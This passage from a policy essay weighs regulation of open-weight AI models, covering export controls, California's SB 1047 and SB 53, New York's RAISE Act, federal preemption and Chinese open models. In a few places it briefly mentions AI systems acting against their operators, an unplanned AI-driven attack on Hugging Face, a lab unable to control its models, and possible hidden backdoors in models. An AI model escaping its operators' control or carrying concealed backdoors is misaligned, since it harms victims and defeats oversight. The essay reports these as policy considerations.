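Anthropic had objected that people could get the same ability from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web compared this with an argument supporters of open weights made a month later, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. The comparison is fair, but Anthropic could add safeguards and switch its models back on, which nobody could have done for weights already on other people's computers.

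Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Zuckerberg writes in Meta's August essay that chip controls have slowed foreign labs, and Amodei wants to tighten those controls. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) argues that they can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. A delay would still help if defenders used the time. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more skeptical of export controls and would focus more on the firms that give people access to models. That could help with criminals who rent a hosted model, but a gang that runs the weights on its own chips doesn't need such a firm.

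### What enforcement would take

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen imagined a world government watching every computer, and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs". This might fairly describe how a government would enforce a law against possessing a model that millions of people had already downloaded, but it poorly describes enforcement of a law on training the largest models. Such training takes enormous data centers that only a few companies have, and inspectors could visit all of them without checking personal computers.

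His objection gets stronger with time, though, because of the falling costs that Toner described. A rule that began with a dozen inspections could end in mass surveillance. Legislators who take this seriously can still restrict the newest capabilities, but they should let each restriction lapse once too many people can get around it.

The US Constitution may also limit rules on release. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. An official who decides what people may publish can abuse that power even if the weights are dangerous.

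### The bill that failed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill would also have required audits and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers.

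a16z (2024) wrote to its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha said the state should regulate "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users" instead. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that didn't exist, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. None of these objections requires defense to win.

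Democrats on the House Science Committee supported Meta's point about standards, telling the speaker of California's Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". This argument depends on alignment being hard. If developers could easily make a model safe and prove it, they could easily have complied with the bill. The lack of a way to measure safety is a good reason not to make companies certify it, but it is also a reason to doubt a company that says its own model is safe to publish.

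Many critics feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported a concern that this would discourage companies like Meta from releasing any. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill did not ban any existing open model, but predicted that it would phase out open models near the frontier.

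Economics gives them some support. Suppose a release would bring the world $10 billion in benefits and $1 billion in harm. If the developer keeps 2% of the benefits, the share that Nordhaus estimated for innovators, it earns $200 million. A law that made it pay for all the harm would stop the release, even though the release would have left the world $9 billion better off.

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, which is milder than making them pay for every misuse. But no court had decided what reasonable care meant for a model that anyone could retrain, so a company might have kept its weights private to be safe. This uncertainty is an argument for a law that lists the required precautions, so that a company that has taken them knows it can publish its weights.

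Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely quotes a16z's claim that developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for certain hazards. The bill's text at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) were more careful critics, who supported the aim of responsible development and asked for changes to protect open-source work.

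The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to legislators. Their arguments about open source and liability don't apply to an employee who reports a danger.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. Fortune (2024) called a16z's campaign "a winning crusade".

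### The laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

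The arguments that worked against SB 1047 have little force against these laws. The laws don't require anyone to wait for a license, so they should hardly delay a cure. They also don't ban any releases, so what Chinese labs publish is not a reason to oppose them. SB 53 partly addresses Zuckerberg's worst case, a lab that keeps a powerful model to itself, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

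The remaining arguments are that compliance is costly and that companies could face different rules in each of the 50 states. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, welcomed SB 53's allowances for startups but objected that it regulates how companies develop AI and that states rather than Congress were taking the lead. Meta called the law a positive step. In New York, Leading the Future, a political fund that a16z helps finance, campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

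People who fear misuse also object to these laws. A revenue threshold spares startups paperwork, but a lab with little revenue can publish a dangerous model. Neither state can easily make a company in Beijing report to it, either.

The fight over overriding state AI laws began in Congress, where a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge such laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

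In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

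a16z also wants Congress to set a single national standard. The case for one doesn't depend on alignment or defense, because a startup with five employees can't keep up with 50 legislatures however the fight against hackers is going. But it supports a federal law, and doesn't support overriding the states while putting nothing in their place. Wiener's answer in 2024 was that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades, so states that waited for it might wait a long time.

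In 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them at that time, and House Science Committee Democrats cited this against SB 1047. Meta and a16z had both sent the agency comments defending open release. But monitoring requires information, and developers have most of it. Anyone who opposed SB 1047 because there was too little evidence therefore has a reason to support laws that produce more.

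### When nobody meant to commit the crime

Midha's proposal to pursue malicious users follows from Andreessen's view that existing law already covers nearly every bad use of AI. Most criminal law applies to people who intend harm or knowingly risk it. But no human planned the attack on Hugging Face, so prosecutors might find nobody to charge.

Under existing law, Hugging Face could also try to sue OpenAI for negligence. Such a lawsuit works when the victim can identify the company and the company can pay, but it works badly when a stranger runs a downloaded model on rented chips, loses control of it and disappears. If AI systems sometimes act against their operators, and defenders can't reliably stop them, existing law leaves many victims without compensation.

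Legislators can fill that gap without banning open models. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls such bans a terrible idea, but would still require open developers to reduce the foreseeable risks from ordinary use of their models.

### Losing defenders need AI too

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open models. Meta, a16z and many other companies answered with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control them after release. They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

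The best security argument against regulation is that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have. This is a weaker claim than saying defense wins, so it holds up much better if attackers have the advantage. A hospital losing to a gang that uses AI would lose faster without AI of its own. But the argument applies only once attackers have the model. It supports getting existing capabilities to defenders quickly, through open weights or a closed service, and doesn't support publishing a new capability that attackers don't have yet.

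The signers also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology to a handful of providers. This argument too survives if attackers have the advantage, but following it means accepting more harm from attacks. Someone who thinks AI could make a dictatorship permanent may reasonably accept more cybercrime to prevent one. It is much harder to justify accepting a higher chance of a pandemic for the same reason, because a dictator could also exploit the emergency.

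Anthropic hadn't signed, and Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and expects attackers to have a particularly strong advantage in biology. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

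Andreessen could object that tests cause delays and that delays lead to deaths. Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models with the government weakens this objection. If officials also ran their safety tests on those models, they would finish much of the work before training ended. The objection would then apply only to the final tests and to any wait after a model failed.

### Chinese models in American companies

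On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative.

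The chairmen compare this with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen consider AI harder to remove, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if China stops supplying new ones. The dependence comes from needing the next version and the technology built around the current one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving the weights away and selling the surrounding technology. The chairmen also point to licenses that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign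 access to its most advanced models.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI inside products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Senator Tom Cotton has asked for a similar ban for agencies and contractors because auditors might miss a hidden backdoor, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

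These bans are rules on use, and they make some sense as protection against hidden flaws in software that runs a power station. They do almost nothing to prevent misuse because, as Amodei notes, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The chairmen's own report describes an attack that an American purchasing rule wouldn't have prevented. This autumn someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

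Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks it would leave Americans with worse AI. He would rather remove obstacles to American open models, including limits on training data. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already described open models as having "geostrategic value" and let developers decide whether to release them. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

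If attackers have the advantage, the need to compete with China justifies releasing American open models only up to a certain level of capability. A model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would give businesses an American alternative and add little to what criminals can already do. But if the model were much better at hacking, releasing it would help criminals, and China's government could download it too. American developers can compete for customers in other ways, such as price, reliability and openness about how they trained the model.

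The right policy also depends on what it means to lead in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of putting open models to work in factories and robots and learning from the data, which could succeed even if American models stay ahead on tests. A rule that delayed the most powerful American models by a month would matter little in that contest, which would depend much more on whether American manufacturers had cheap models.

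Advocates also say rules would put the United States at a disadvantage because China won't adopt any. A Lawfare essay calls this a fallacy, and China does regulate AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots with the government. Its rules are largely about political control, so they don't prove that it would accept limits on dangerous abilities. Amodei thinks it might accept some limits related to biological weapons, which threaten China too.

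### Whose interests?

Nearly everyone in this debate would profit from winning it. a16z invests in startups that can build on free models, and Meta wants to reach billions of people without depending on a rival's AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it of wanting to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

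Andreessen's fear that large companies will capture regulation has precedents. He cites the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which were meant to deal with "too big to fail" banks, and says those banks are now much larger. The reforms may not have caused that growth, but it is a good reason to ask who could afford to comply with a new law. Thresholds like those in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act partly address this concern by exempting small developers.

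Anthropic and Meta each hold a principle that suits their business on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the freedom to learn "from anything you can observe", which would help Meta catch up. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that AI companies that object to others taking their models' outputs have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books.

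A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and many of these claims can be checked. The text of SB 1047 shows that a16z misdescribed it. Anthropic had an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but the US government's testers also found that it was the most capable open model for hacking. Positions that go against a company's commercial interest deserve extra weight. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though he says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Even these positions may conflict with the companies' interests less than they seem to. Mandatory tests are easier for a company that already has a large testing team, and Google and OpenAI may value light regulation more than they fear free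 competitors.

### What supporters of restriction must assume

People who want to restrict open weights must also assume that the restrictions will cover the models attackers would use. Like defenders in general, they have to prevent every failure, because a single lab that publishes its weights can undo everyone else's restraint.

Suppose ten labs can build a dangerous model, and each would publish or leak it after five years on average. If they act independently and at a constant rate, the average wait for the first release is only

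5 / 10 = 0.5 years

If eight of the ten labs agree to hold back and keep their word, the average wait for one of the other two is 5 / 2 = 2.5 years. A restriction can therefore be worth having even if it is sure to fail eventually. But its supporters have to say how they would get most of the labs, including the Chinese ones, to agree, and what defenders would do with the extra two years.

They also have to assume that someone can recognize a dangerous model before its release. According to an analysis in Just Security, export licenses would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

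Keeping weights private also helps less if the company that holds them can't control its models, as OpenAI couldn't in July. It prevents misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't protect against people inside the lab or the AI itself.

Finally, supporters of restriction have to trust whoever decides what to restrict. When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June 2026, hospitals and software companies that used Fable 5 for their own defense lost access along with everyone else. A government that can order this for a good reason could also misuse the power or make a mistake. Legislators can reduce the trust required by making officials publish their reasons, giving developers a quick appeal to a court, and letting each restriction expire unless the legislature renews it. These safeguards would not stop a government that ignored its courts, and supporters have to judge whether that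 is less likely than the disaster they want to prevent.
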